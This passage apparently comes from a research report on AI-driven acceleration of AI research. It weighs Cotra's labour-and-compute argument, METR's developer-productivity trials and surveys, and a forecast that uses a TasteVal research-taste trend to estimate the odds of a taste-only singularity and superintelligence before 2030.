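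These are very different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing for training. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
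2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour $L$ and computing for experiments $C$. In a simple model where they matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to $L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$. With $C$ unchanged, a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it requires still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times.

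Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to this estimate. The match is weak evidence, though, because people often misjudge their own speed. The second step also depends heavily on the exponent for labour. If it were 0.7, speeding up algorithms by 2.5 times would require only $2.5^{1/0.7}\approx3.7$ times as much labour, compared with 6.3 times when the exponents are equal.

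Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as fast, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In a simple model where research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code does double research output ($8^{1/3}=2$). But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

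The estimates also matter for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show which is right.

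### Trials of developer productivity

Randomized trials can measure time savings without relying on anyone's impression. METR's first trial involved 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent.

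The setting may explain why models with good benchmark scores didn't speed up the work. The projects were large and had high standards, and the developers had a lot of knowledge about them that the models lacked. Writing instructions, waiting and correcting the code can take more time than an agent saves, even if the agent could eventually solve the task by itself.

METR began a second trial later in 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both point estimates were more favourable to AI than the first trial's, but neither result was statistically significant.

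By then the method had started to fail, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) accompanied a change in the experiment's design. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with such tasks, so leaving them out makes it look less useful. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long a single task took. METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimates.

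Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on unreliable self-reports. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times, but a median change in the value of people's work of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Somebody who makes an extra chart in ten minutes instead of an hour has worked six times as fast, but the chart may be worth very little. When answering the same question about different dates, respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

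METR's fixed-task pilot in November 2026 avoided the problem of withheld tasks, because everyone had AI and nobody could choose the task. But the 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model applies to one self-contained problem with a clear measure, so the pilot reintroduces most of the differences between a bounded task and real research.

### Putting TasteVal's trend into a forecast

TasteVal provides a rate of improvement for research taste, which forecasters need. In the AI Futures Model, a "taste-only singularity" occurs when improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. How likely this is depends on how quickly taste improves as models become more generally capable.

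Jaffe and Sherburn measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had set the model's existing parameters by judgment, and they implied a doubling about every 8 points. Replacing that figure with 4.6 raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent and the probability of superintelligence before 2030 from 46 to 69 percent.

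The calculation rests on what Jaffe and Sherburn call "rate transfer". They assume that for each ECI point, the logarithm of the compute multiplier grows as fast in frontier research as it does on TasteVal. The levels may differ. If agents' multipliers were always five times lower in frontier research, the doubling rate would be the same. But suppose only a share $r$ of the growth carries over:

$$\log M_{\text{frontier}} = r\,\log M_{\text{TasteVal}} + \text{constant}$$

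If a fraction $r$ of the growth carries over to real research, the frontier multiplier doubles every $4.6/r$ points. At $r=0.575$ this equals 8 points, the value already in the model. If $r$ is lower, TasteVal's result should make the forecast slower.

None of the evidence on messiness, hidden scores or computer use measures $r$ for research taste. The similar trends on cleaner and messier tasks are weak evidence for rate transfer, and the slow growth at OpenAI that Naam describes is evidence against it. Even with perfect transfer, the measurement is uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes 8.

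Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as picking problems, improve at the same rate. Suppose picking problems accounts for half of taste and still improves at TasteVal's old rate of one doubling per 15.7 points. Averaging the two growth rates gives a doubling every

$$\frac{2}{1/4.6+1/15.7}\approx7.1$$

points, which removes most of the difference from Kokotajlo's value. A further assumption is that the fast trend since December 2025 continues, although the strongest submissions so far relied on tuning and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. Progress could slow once those run out, or speed up if companies start training models directly for experimental taste.
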